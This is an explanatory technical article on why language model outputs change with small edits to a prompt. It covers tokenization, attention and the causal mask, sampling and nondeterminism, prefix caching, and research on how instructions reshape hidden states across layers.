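# Sensitivity of language model outputs to small changes in prompt context

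## How a chat model reads a prompt

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that the item comes next. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude produce a reply by repeating this calculation, one item at a time. The prompt is all the text before the reply, including the user's question and any instructions a developer has put ahead of it. Changing a word, or even adding a space, changes the numbers the network receives as input and may lead to a different reply.

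Some edits, such as adding a request for Spanish, should change a model's answer, but edits that leave the prompt's meaning alone can change it too, an effect researchers call prompt sensitivity. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) notes that prompts with the same meaning routinely produce different outputs, and that larger models and standard instruction tuning raise average scores without eliminating the problem. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) defines the term more narrowly, as a computable quantity: the difference in the log probability of the next token between two prompts that mean the same thing.

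Both kinds of edit work through the same mechanism, which a short prompt can illustrate. The developer's instruction is "You are a helpful assistant. Answer in English." The user asks "Why is the sky blue?"

### From messages to tokens

A chat model receives the separate messages in a chat window as a single sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running language models, stresses that a chat model only continues a sequence, like any other language model. A chat template turns the messages into that sequence. For the example, it writes a marker that opens the system message (the developer's instruction, which usually comes first), the instruction, a marker that opens the user's turn, and then the question. Many templates finish with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead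 of replying to it.

Each model learns its markers in training, and the markers differ between models. Hugging Face's guide compares two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, but trained with different markers. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a single dedicated separator token, which the developers also included in the data for the first stage of training so that the model would learn it before the later stages. In the model's input, the boundary between instruction and question consists only of tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text.

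A token, the unit of text a model reads and writes, is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. A typical tokenizer would split "Why is the sky blue?" into six tokens, five words (most with their leading space attached) and a question mark. It splits rare words into several tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's chat models, and used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a vocabulary item from a token, which is one occurrence of that item. The two full stops in the example's system message are two tokens but one vocabulary item.

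The model then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector per vocabulary item. The lookup gives a token the same vector wherever it appears, so the model needs another way to represent word order. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector that depends only on the token's position, but many later models encode position in the attention step instead.

### Through the layers

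The model keeps one vector for each token position and updates it layer by layer. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. Models differ in size. The one in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

Each layer adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the name "residual stream" to the running sum at each position, which is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so information about a word in the prompt can remain there for many layers before it is used.

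Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, the operation by which a position takes in information from other positions, in weighted amounts. A layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the hidden states by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors per position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query expresses what a position is looking for, the key what a position has to offer, and the value what it will pass on. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ depends on how well the query of one matches the key of the other:

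$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that a single position gets nearly all the weight. The weights for position $i$ add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$. Another learned matrix converts this output back to the size of the residual stream. At the position of "blue", for instance, some head might put most of its weight on "sky" and copy information about the sky into the stream at "blue". Elhage and colleagues point out that the calculation of which positions a head weights is separable from the calculation of what it copies from them, so an edit to the prompt can disturb either one.

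The second addition comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe its first half as a set of pattern detectors and its second half as a set of vectors, one for each detector, that the network adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly that detector responds. With $x_i^{l}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, and leaving out a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in range, the whole layer is

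$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{Attn}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

Attention is the only term that involves more than one position, so "helpful assistant" can affect the computation at "blue" only through an attention head.

Both formulas stop at position $i$ because of the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues implement it by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before computing the weights, which makes those weights exactly zero. The mask is needed because, in training, the model learns to predict each token of a text from the ones before it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the mask, a position could look up the token it is supposed to predict. As a result of the mask, the hidden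 states over "You are a helpful assistant" are the same whatever question follows, but those over the question depend on the instruction before it.

### From the last position to a reply

Only the final position can draw on the whole prompt, and the model takes its prediction from there. It multiplies the last hidden state at that position by an unembedding matrix and gets one score, a logit, for each item in the vocabulary. (In GPT-2 and a number of other models, as Dar and colleagues note, this is the embedding matrix again, used in the other direction.) The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

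$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or the developer picks. As an invented example, suppose that only three tokens could start the reply, "The" with a logit of 5, "Sunlight" with 4 and "Blue" with 2. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. At temperature 0.5 they are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. Lowering the temperature makes the token with the highest logit more probable, and at temperature 0, by convention, the software always picks that token.

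At temperatures above 0, the model draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. Most systems first trim the list: top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of candidates, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold. A threshold of 0.9 in the example would leave "The" and "Sunlight". The result can still vary at a low temperature. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which sets out a protocol for asking models the same question many times, reports that more than one candidate usually survives the trimming at a temperature of 0.3.

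The chosen token is then added to the end of the sequence and becomes context for predicting the next one, like every token before it. A reply that happens to start with "Sunlight" therefore continues from a different text than one that starts with "The", and the two replies can differ more with each added token.

Because of the causal mask, later tokens cannot alter the hidden states of earlier ones, so the keys and values at earlier positions never change. The software stores them for each layer in a KV cache (for "key" and "value") instead of recomputing the whole sequence for each new token. For each new token, the model computes one new query, key and value per head and compares the query with the stored keys. According to Hugging Face's *Caching*, the computation needed for attention at each step then grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, rather than with its square. If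 a prompt includes "Answer in English", the model generates its reply using the keys and values stored for those words and for every token since, without processing the words again.

### Three reasons for two different answers

A model may give different answers to two prompts. If the prompts were identical, the difference is due to chance. Otherwise, they may have had the same meaning in different words, or they may have been requests for different things.

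Most of the random variation in a model's outputs comes from sampling, but setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all of it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the American AI company Thinking Machines, reports 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 on a large open model, Qwen3-235B. The runs produced 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". They differed because the server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. When the company rewrote the software to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

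Noise this small has a noticeable effect only when the leading candidate tokens have similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise across several models and types of hardware and found that its effect was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Rewording a prompt changes the input itself, so its effect is separate from the variation between identical runs. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) compared the two on a pair of small models, dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0, exact repeats gave 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. Synonyms and light rephrasing raised this to 0.57 and 0.27. At temperature 0.7, nearly every answer was unique whether or not the prompt had changed, so the measure could not show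 the effect of rewording. The study is small, and its measure counts a harmless change of phrase as a new answer. Still, it shows why comparing two wordings requires repeated runs of each, because a difference between single runs could be due to chance.

An instruction change is an edit that asks for something different, such as another persona (the character a model speaks as) or another language, so the model's answer should change. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) uses a pocket calculator to show which changes should affect an answer. The calculator should give a new result when someone enters new numbers, but not when someone mentions the result they hope for. A paraphrase is like the second case because the user still wants the same thing. If the question has one right answer, at least one of two conflicting replies is wrong. In open-ended writing, a varied reply may do no harm,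 so prompt sensitivity is usually, but not always, a fault.

It can be hard to tell whether two similar prompts make the same request. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked out genes from a fixed table of results. Each prompt gave stable selections when repeated, but the selection shifted between two similar prompts. However, one prompt emphasised statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, and a biologist could fairly read those as different requests.

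Studies that pool the two kinds of edit are even harder to interpret. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in how original the ideas were, the choice of model for 41%, and repetition of the same prompt on the same model for 11%. The prompt accounted for only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas, and repetition for 34%. However, the prompts ranged from a version with typing errors to one that assigned a highly creative persona, so the 36% is not a measure of prompt sensitivity, and much of it may come from models following their instructions.

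### The four prompts

The running example from here on uses instruction changes only. It has four prompts, all with the same question and the same chat template:

| Prompt | System message | User message |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, English | You are a helpful assistant. Answer in English. | Why is the sky blue? |
| Assistant, Spanish | You are a helpful assistant. Answer in Spanish. | Why is the sky blue? |
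| Pirate, English | You are a pirate captain. Answer in English. | Why is the sky blue? |
| Pirate, Spanish | You are a pirate captain. Answer in Spanish. | Why is the sky blue? |

Researchers can vary the persona and the language independently, so they can study the effect of each instruction separately and then their combined effect.

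## How a changed word reaches the tokens after it

In a model with a causal mask, changing one word in the prompt can change the model's representations only at the edited position and the positions after it. Rounding may still cause very slight differences at earlier positions, but it may also do so between two runs of the same prompt.

The four prompts show how much the position of an edit matters. The table assumes that the two personas have the same number of tokens as each other, and that the two languages do too.

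| Part of the prompt | After changing "English" to "Spanish" | After changing "helpful assistant" to "pirate captain" |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker and "You are a" | same | same |
| The two persona words | same | changed |
| Full stop and "Answer in" | same | changed |
| The language word | changed | changed |
| "Why is the sky blue?" and the markers around it | changed | changed |

Because the language request comes after the persona, the persona can affect the hidden states of the language tokens, but the request can't affect those of the persona tokens at any layer. For example, "English" starts from the same embedding in the assistant prompt and the pirate prompt, but its hidden state can differ between them from the first attention step onward.

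### Prefix caching

Companies that serve language models rely on this rule to save money. Many requests begin with the same long instructions, so a server can keep the KV cache from one request and reuse it for the next, which is called prefix caching or prompt caching. According to its documentation, OpenAI's cache holds the keys and values for the unchanged tokens at the beginning of a prompt, and nothing after the first change can match a stored entry. Cloudflare, which hosts open models, likewise states in its *prompt caching* guide that one different token invalidates the cache from that point onward.

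Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the equivalent guide for Claude, describes a fixed order for each request: definitions of the tools the model may use, then the system message, then the conversation. A change to one part invalidates the cache for that part and everything after it. If a developer rewords a tool's description, the server must reprocess the whole request. If a user adds an image to the conversation, the cached tools and system message remain valid.

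Switching the example from English to Spanish would leave the cache valid up to "Answer in", while switching the persona would leave only "You are a". In practice, all four prompts are far too short to cache. The minimum is 1,024 tokens for OpenAI's current models and 512 for Anthropic's newest, and both companies store prefixes only up to certain breakpoints. Anthropic charges between 2.5% and 10% of the normal input price for cached tokens, depending on the model.

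Caching is good evidence that an edit does not change earlier positions. If their keys and values depended on the text that followed, reusing them with a new question would corrupt the answers, and developers would notice. Caching is weaker evidence about later positions, because a provider would discard their cached entries even if the edit had barely altered them.

### New values and new weights

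An edit spreads from one position to another only through attention. A head's output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the values at positions up to $i$, $o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$.

A different word at an earlier position brings a different value $v$ and a different key $k$. The new value changes what position $i$ takes in from there. The new key changes how well that position matches the query at $i$, and so how much weight it gets. With primes for quantities after the edit, the total change in the output splits exactly into two sums:

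$$o'_i - o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(v'_j - v_j) \;+\; \sum_{j \le i} (a'_{ij} - a_{ij})\, v'_j.$$

In the first sum, the old weights apply to the new values, and the second sum contains the effect of the new weights. The weights at $i$ always add up to 1, so a new key at one position also changes the weights on all the others. The query at $i$ stays the same in the first layer, but changes from the second layer on because the hidden state at $i$ has changed.

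### A calculation with three positions

A toy model can show how the first sum builds up over layers. It has two layers, three positions and one attention head, with no feed-forward network or normalisation, and its values equal the hidden states. The attention weights are the same in both layers and stay fixed when the input changes. Position 1 can attend only to itself, with weight 1. Position 2 puts weight 0.6 on position 1 and 0.4 on itself, and position 3 puts weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on positions 1, 2 and 3.

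The edit replaces the first vector, $(1,0)$, with $(0,1)$, which is a shift of $u = (-1, 1)$. Each layer adds the head's output to what a position already holds, so the shift at a position after a layer is its old shift plus the weighted sum of the old shifts at all the positions it attends to:

| Position | Shift at the input | Shift after layer 1 | Shift after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $u$ | $u + 1 \cdot u = 2u$ | $2u + 1 \cdot 2u = 4u$ |
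| 2 | $0$ | $0.6u$ | $0.6u + 0.6 \cdot 2u + 0.4 \cdot 0.6u = 2.04u$ |
| 3 | $0$ | $0.5u$ | $0.5u + 0.5 \cdot 2u + 0.3 \cdot 0.6u + 0.2 \cdot 0.5u = 1.78u$ |

After one layer, the last position has moved by $(-0.5, 0.5)$, all of it directly from position 1. After two layers, it has moved by $(-1.78, 1.78)$. The 1.78 is the sum of 0.5 that it already held, 1.0 from position 1, 0.18 from position 2 and 0.1 from itself. Position 2 was not edited, but it had picked up the change in the first layer. In the pirate prompt, "Answer in English" can pass information about the persona to the question in the same way.

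The shift at the last position is now larger than the original edit because the toy model only adds. Real models rescale their vectors and can cancel what earlier layers added, but in the models Liu and Chu measured, the difference between two prompts' vectors still grows with depth.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of this sum. The paper bounds the sensitivity of one position's final vector to a small change in another position's input by adding up the contributions of every path between the two through the layers. Each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it, with an extra term wherever the vector can also stay in place through the residual stream. The toy model has three paths from position 1 to position 3. The change can stay at position 1 for a layer and then cross ($2 \times 0.5 = 1$), pass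 through position 2 ($0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$), or cross at once and then stay ($0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.6$). These again add up to 1.78. The same shift applied to position 2 would move the last position by only 0.78, partly because fewer paths start there. The paper cites a similar earlier result, that the causal mask makes a model more sensitive to tokens near the start of a text. Like the toy calculation, the bound leaves out the edit's effect on the attention weights.

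Letting the weights change can make a large difference. Suppose the second and third vectors are $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$, and the new key at position 1 lowers its score with the query at position 3 by about 1.39. The weights at position 3 then change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32. The new value alone would still shift the first layer's output by $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The new weights add $(0.42, -0.12)$, for a total shift of $(-0.08, 0.38)$, so the change in weights nearly cancels the change in value in the first coordinate.

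Trained models show signs of both effects. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted Wikipedia passages and recorded how the 144 attention heads of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, responded. When they replaced 30% of the tokens at random, the heads whose attention became more spread out tended to be induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. The correlation between a head's induction score and the increase in spread was 0.57. They also restored the clean output of one head at a time in the corrupted run. This improved the model's predictions most for heads that copy the tokens they attend to, with a correlation of 0.73 after controlling for the head's layer and output size. Both results are correlations across heads, so neither proves that copying causes the damage to spread.

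### Measuring the spread in trained models

One way to map the spread directly is to disturb a single token's vector and record what happens everywhere else. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, did this with three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: GPT-2-XL, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. He multiplied the vector at one position $i$ by $1 - \varepsilon$ at the model's input, with $\varepsilon$ usually 0.05, and compared every later hidden state with the undisturbed run. The results form a response matrix for each layer. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the length of the change at position $j$ caused by the disturbance at position $i$:

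$$C_{ij} = \lVert x'_j - x_j \rVert.$$

The causal mask makes every entry with $j < i$ zero.

Luick's inputs were 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again. Apart from the disturbed position and those just after it, the strongest response came 63 positions later. Disturbing the 10th token, for example, had a marked effect at position 73, where the model has to predict the repeat of that token at position 74 and can do so only by using the first copy. In the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, the peak was 64 positions later, on the repeated token itself, and it moved to 63 mostly between about layers 15 and 20 of 26. A token's influence is therefore strongest where the model has a use for that token, rather than simply fading with distance.

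The responses were also proportional to the disturbance as long as $\varepsilon$ was below about 0.1, so halving the disturbance halved the effect. The toy model behaves the same way. However, Luick used only random tokens, and replacing "English" with "Spanish" swaps one vector for another instead of shrinking it by 5%. Proportionality may not hold for an edit of that size.

Barbero and colleagues replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B while studying the attention sink, the tendency of attention heads to put most of their weight on the first token, which is often a special marker for the beginning of the text. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to the first one, but none can update it. The first token's representation is therefore the same in every prompt that begins with the same marker, and a head with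 nothing useful to add can attend to it harmlessly. In one head that Barbero and colleagues examined, the marker's value vector was also very short, so attending to it added almost nothing to the residual stream.

The sink limits how far an edit spreads. If position 3 in the toy model first gave 80% of its weight to a fixed marker and divided the rest as before, its shift after one layer would fall from $0.5u$ to $0.1u$. Weights this large are common in Llama 3.1, where 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. When Barbero and colleagues removed the marker from Gemma 7B's input, changing "greatest" to "best" disturbed the other positions much more. This comparison probably overstates the sink's effect, because removing the marker also damages the model. In small models that the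 same researchers trained with a fixed marker, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

An edit also has only a limited number of layers in which to spread. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) shows that changing a hidden state partway through the network leaves the keys and values in the layers below unchanged, so only later layers can pass the change on. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) picture the hidden states as a grid, with tokens from left to right and layers from bottom to top, in which an edit can affect only what lies above it and to its right. They used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another, to test when later tokens take in the information they need. They gave Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, several questions and answers that paired countries with capitals, followed by "Russia". They then replaced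 the hidden state at "Russia" with the one from a run that had "Japan" there instead. When they replaced it at a layer up to 21, the model answered "Tokyo". From layer 22, it answered "Moscow", because the tokens after "Russia" had already taken in the original country.

### Typos and inserted words

Each edit so far has replaced one token with another, but a spelling mistake often increases the number of tokens. A tokenizer with a single token for "Spanish" probably has none for "Spansih", so it would split the misspelled word into several fragments, each with its own embedding. The model then has to infer the word from its fragments, and every later token shifts by one or more positions.

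In Chan and colleagues' experiments, randomly substituting or shuffling tokens kept the number of tokens the same, while typos, other character errors and even synonyms could change it. Replacing 5% of characters with ones from neighbouring keys made GPT-2's continuations differ from the originals by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with only 0.18 for replacing 5% of tokens with random ones. But the typos affected many more words, because if each character has a 5% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has about a 23% chance of containing an error.

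Inserting a word also shifts the position of every token after it. Adding "very" to "You are a helpful assistant", for example, moves "helpful" and "assistant" one place along. In models that add a position vector to each embedding, as the original transformer did, this changes the input to the first layer at every later token, before any attention takes place. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the match between them depends on the distance between the two tokens. The distance between two tokens after "very" stays the same, but tokens before it are now one step further from those after it, so the attention weight between them can change even if neither word has.

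The shift also makes hidden states harder to compare between prompts. The hidden state at position 12 may belong to "sky" in one prompt and to "the" in the other, so comparing them reveals little about the edit's effect. Chan and colleagues therefore limited their patching to edits that keep the token count the same. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes another solution, which is padding the end of the shorter instruction with blank tokens so that the text after it keeps the same position numbers.

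### Instructions before or after the question

Moving an instruction changes which hidden states it can affect. In the four prompts, "Answer in Spanish" comes before the question, so the states over "Why is the sky blue?" can already reflect the request. If the instruction came after the question, those states would be the same whether it named English or Spanish. The model would have to combine the question with the language request at the few positions before the reply and in the reply itself.

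In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) measured how much a similar arrangement lowered accuracy in reading tests, where each prompt had a passage, a question and four possible answers. They ran 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters on four datasets. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last. Putting the passage last was hardly better than leaving it out. The final position could attend to the passage in both orders, but when the passage came last, the model had processed the four answers without any information from the passage.

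Their tests gave little support to two other explanations. Five examples of the passage-last order in the prompt raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, which suggests the problem wasn't just that this order is rare in training. The models repeated the answers correctly 94.7% of the time, slightly more often than in the other order, so they probably hadn't forgotten them by the end of the passage.

Several experiments suggest that the causal mask contributes to the accuracy gap between passage-first and passage-last prompts. When Ok and Lee patched the answers' hidden states from a passage-first run into a passage-last run, accuracy rose by 6.0 points. Repeating the answers after the passage raised it by 8.2 points, a little over half of the gap. The gap was only 2.3 points in Flan-T5, which reads its prompt without a causal mask, and close to zero in Dream, a diffusion model that also lets tokens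 attend in both directions. Blocking attention from the answers to the passage in the passage-first order reduced accuracy to 42.5%, well below the 54.5% for the passage-last order, so the blocking probably also hurt accuracy in some other way.

Tests do not show that instructions work best at the start of a prompt, even though everything after them can attend to them there. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) had five small models label single sentences by news topic or sentiment. Some prompts kept the instruction next to the question. Others gave the instruction and the list of labels first, then the sentence, and asked for the answer at the end. The second arrangement was worse in all ten combinations of model and task, by 6 to 47 percentage points. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that models may treat a lone sentence separated from its instruction as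 text to continue rather than classify, but they did not test this. The same change made little difference on two reasoning benchmarks.

Models also did better with a late or nearby instruction in other studies. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark in which models fill blanks in long documents, scores improved as the instruction moved closer to the blank. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that models solving competition mathematics problems generally did slightly better with the instruction after the question, though the effect was small compared with other choices in the test. The mask determines which hidden states an instruction can affect, but how well a model uses those states probably also depends on distance and on the formats the model saw in training.

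Repeating the whole prompt avoids the choice, because every token in the second copy can attend to all of the first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven commercial models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and fell significantly in none. Adding full stops to reach the same length did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated words. Repetition takes considerable extra memory and computation when prompts are long. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, note that a second copy doubles the size of the KV cache and quadruples the attention computation for the prompt, and they propose repeating only the tokens that are hardest to predict.

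Order matters less when a model reasons in writing before it answers, since each token of the reasoning comes after the whole prompt and can attend to all of it. Leviathan and colleagues found that when models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt helped in 5 of 28 cases, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in the rest. Ok and Lee tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash and found a gap between the two orders of 11.8 points when it answered directly and 2.0 points when it reasoned first.

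Developers do not always control the order of text in a prompt. OpenAI's interface has a separate field for instructions that apply only to the current request. From GPT-6.2 onward, the company's models receive the contents of that field after the conversation, so a developer can change the instructions without losing the cached text before them.

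## The size and shape of the change inside the model

Replacing "English" with "Spanish" in an instruction can change the hidden state at every later position. If a model reads "Why is the sky blue?" under both instructions, subtracting one state from the other gives a vector of several thousand numbers. That vector may reflect the language request in general, or only how the request combines with a question about the sky. To find out which, researchers run many texts under both instructions. They then have a cloud of points for each instruction, with one point per text, and look for a rule that turns one cloud into the other.

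*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) examined how prompts change the hidden states of six models. OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B read only text, while BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B also read images. The three text datasets and three image datasets each had between 1,000 and 1,920 items that varied in two ways. One text dataset contained 1,920 short stories covering every combination of eight topics and eight emotions. The models read each story once with the prompt "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?" The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in every layer. In the chat models, both versions of the prompt end with the same marker, which opens the assistant's turn.

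### Growth with depth

If $X^A$ and $X^B$ are tables of these states under the two prompts, with one row per text, the normalised change is

$$\frac{\lVert X^B - X^A \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^A \rVert_F^2}.$$

The numerator sums the squared differences over all texts and coordinates, and the denominator sums the squares of the original states' coordinates. The ratio was between about 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers and rose almost steadily with depth, reaching 0.1 to 1 in the last layers. The curve was similar in all the models. The square root of the ratio gives the typical change as a share of a state's length, which was 1% to 10% in early layers and about 30% to 100% in the last ones.

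The change should be small in the early layers, because the final token is the same in both prompts and attention brings in the difference between them only gradually.

The change was largest when the first prompt was an unrelated question, such as "What is the capital of France?", and smallest when the two prompts were closely related, such as asking whether a story expresses joy and whether it expresses sadness. The measure gives only the size of the change, and two clouds could be far apart but have exactly the same arrangement of points.

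### Five maps from one cloud to the other

To describe the shape of the change, Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted five kinds of map, each more flexible than the one before. A map applies the same rule to every text. In the formulas below, $x$ is a text's state under the first prompt, and $a$ and $b$ are the average states under the first and second prompts.

| Map | Formula | What it does to the cloud |
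|---|---|---|
| Translation | $b + (x-a)$ | Moves every point by the same vector |
| Rigid map with uniform scaling | $b + c\,(x-a)Q$ | Also rotates or reflects the cloud (the matrix $Q$) and enlarges or shrinks it evenly (the number $c$) |
| Axis scaling | $b + (x-a)QD$ | Keeps the rotation, then stretches each coordinate by its own factor (the diagonal matrix $D$) |
| Affine | $b + (x-a)M$ | Makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of all the old ones (any matrix $M$) |
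| Nonlinear | $b + g(x-a)$ | Can also bend the cloud (a small neural network $g$) |

They fitted each map $f$ on four fifths of the texts and tested it on the rest. The score is the share of the squared distance between the two clouds that the map removes:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert X^B - f(X^A)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^B - X^A\rVert_F^2}.$$

Each map's contribution is its gain over the previous map. Translation contributed the most for every type of prompt pair. The affine map came second and the rigid map third, while axis scaling and the nonlinear map added similarly small amounts. Translation dominated in the early layers, and the other contributions grew towards the last layers. Translation contributed less in the early layers of OPT-2.7B than in those of the other two text models, perhaps partly because OPT-2.7B is the only one of the three without instruction training.

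If a persona request and a language request each only shifted the model's state by a fixed vector, their effects would add. The scores don't rule out more complicated effects, and they may understate how well the more flexible maps fit, because the researchers had at most about 1,500 texts to fit them with. In a model with 4,096 numbers per state, $M$ has almost 17 million entries. The researchers also describe the nonlinear share as a lower bound, since a larger network might explain more.

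### Why a common shift cannot regroup the texts

A translation by a vector $s$ cancels out of any comparison between two texts:

$$(x_i + s) - (x_j + s) = x_i - x_j.$$

Like translation, rotation preserves every distance between texts, and uniform scaling multiplies every distance by the same number, so each text keeps the same nearest neighbours under all three. But the prompts did change the neighbours. In the upper layers, the emotion prompt brought stories with the same emotion closer together, and the topic prompt did not. Translation therefore cannot explain this regrouping, even though it can account for most of the squared distance between the clouds.

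An invented example with two coordinates shows what the affine map adds by mixing them. Four stories start out grouped by topic:

| Story | Before | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Career, joy | (3, −1) | (3, 1) |
| Career, sadness | (1, −3) | (−1, −3) |
| Travel, joy | (−1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Travel, sadness | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |

Before the change, two stories on the same topic with different emotions are 2.8 apart, and two with the same emotion on different topics are 5.7 apart. Emotion and topic each affect both coordinates equally, so stretching the coordinates separately always leaves the second distance twice the first. Rotating by 45 degrees first would line emotion up with one coordinate, but the axis-scaling map has to keep the rotation that best aligned the two clouds, which here is no rotation. In the affine map in the table, each new coordinate is 1.25 times one old coordinate plus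 0.75 times the other. This swaps the two distances, so the stories are now grouped by emotion.

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 20 system messages with no system message in 17 models. Their similarity measure ignores translation, rotation and uniform scaling, so it detects only changes in how the tokens' hidden states are arranged relative to one another. A score of 1 means the same arrangement, and they counted the layers that scored below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, an average of about 50% of layers fell below that threshold with persona instructions, and about 5% with minimal instructions. But a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the change in hidden state at every layer, with at least 85% accuracy. Evidently, an instruction can be detectable at every layer while rearranging only some of them. These percentages can't be compared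 directly with Cheng and Kriegeskorte's results, because the measure compares tokens within one input rather than different texts.

### Replacing one state

A map that fits well might still describe a change that has no effect on the reply. To test this, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran each model on the first prompt, replaced the hidden state at the final prompt token in one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue generating. This is activation patching with a calculated state instead of a recorded one. They also patched in the state recorded under the second prompt, which gives an upper bound on what any map could achieve.

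Axis scaling moved the grouping of the texts part of the way towards the target. The affine map was the first to nearly recover the target grouping, and the nonlinear map did slightly better. The replies improved more gradually. Many already addressed the second question with translation, and each more flexible map brought the scores closer to the ceiling.

In the researchers' examples from LLaVA-OneVision, the model was given a photograph and asked for the capital of France, and it answered "Paris". When they then applied translation alone towards the prompt "How many people are in this image?", it answered "two" for one photograph after another. With the rigid map, the answers varied with the photograph. When the first prompt was instead "Are there people in this image?", translation alone matched the ceiling's count for four of the five photographs shown that had people in them, but the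 model still answered "no" for the two that had none. The rigid map succeeded in several of these cases without changing which images were neighbours, so the evidence that mixing is necessary is stronger for the grouping than for the replies.

The intervention also left the first prompt's keys and values in place at all earlier positions, so later layers could still attend to the original question. Even the ceiling is therefore not the same as running the second prompt. The prompts were single instructions without examples or long contexts, and results may differ for longer inputs. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that a longer context straightens the path traced by successive tokens' states in Gemma-2-27B, mostly in its middle layers.

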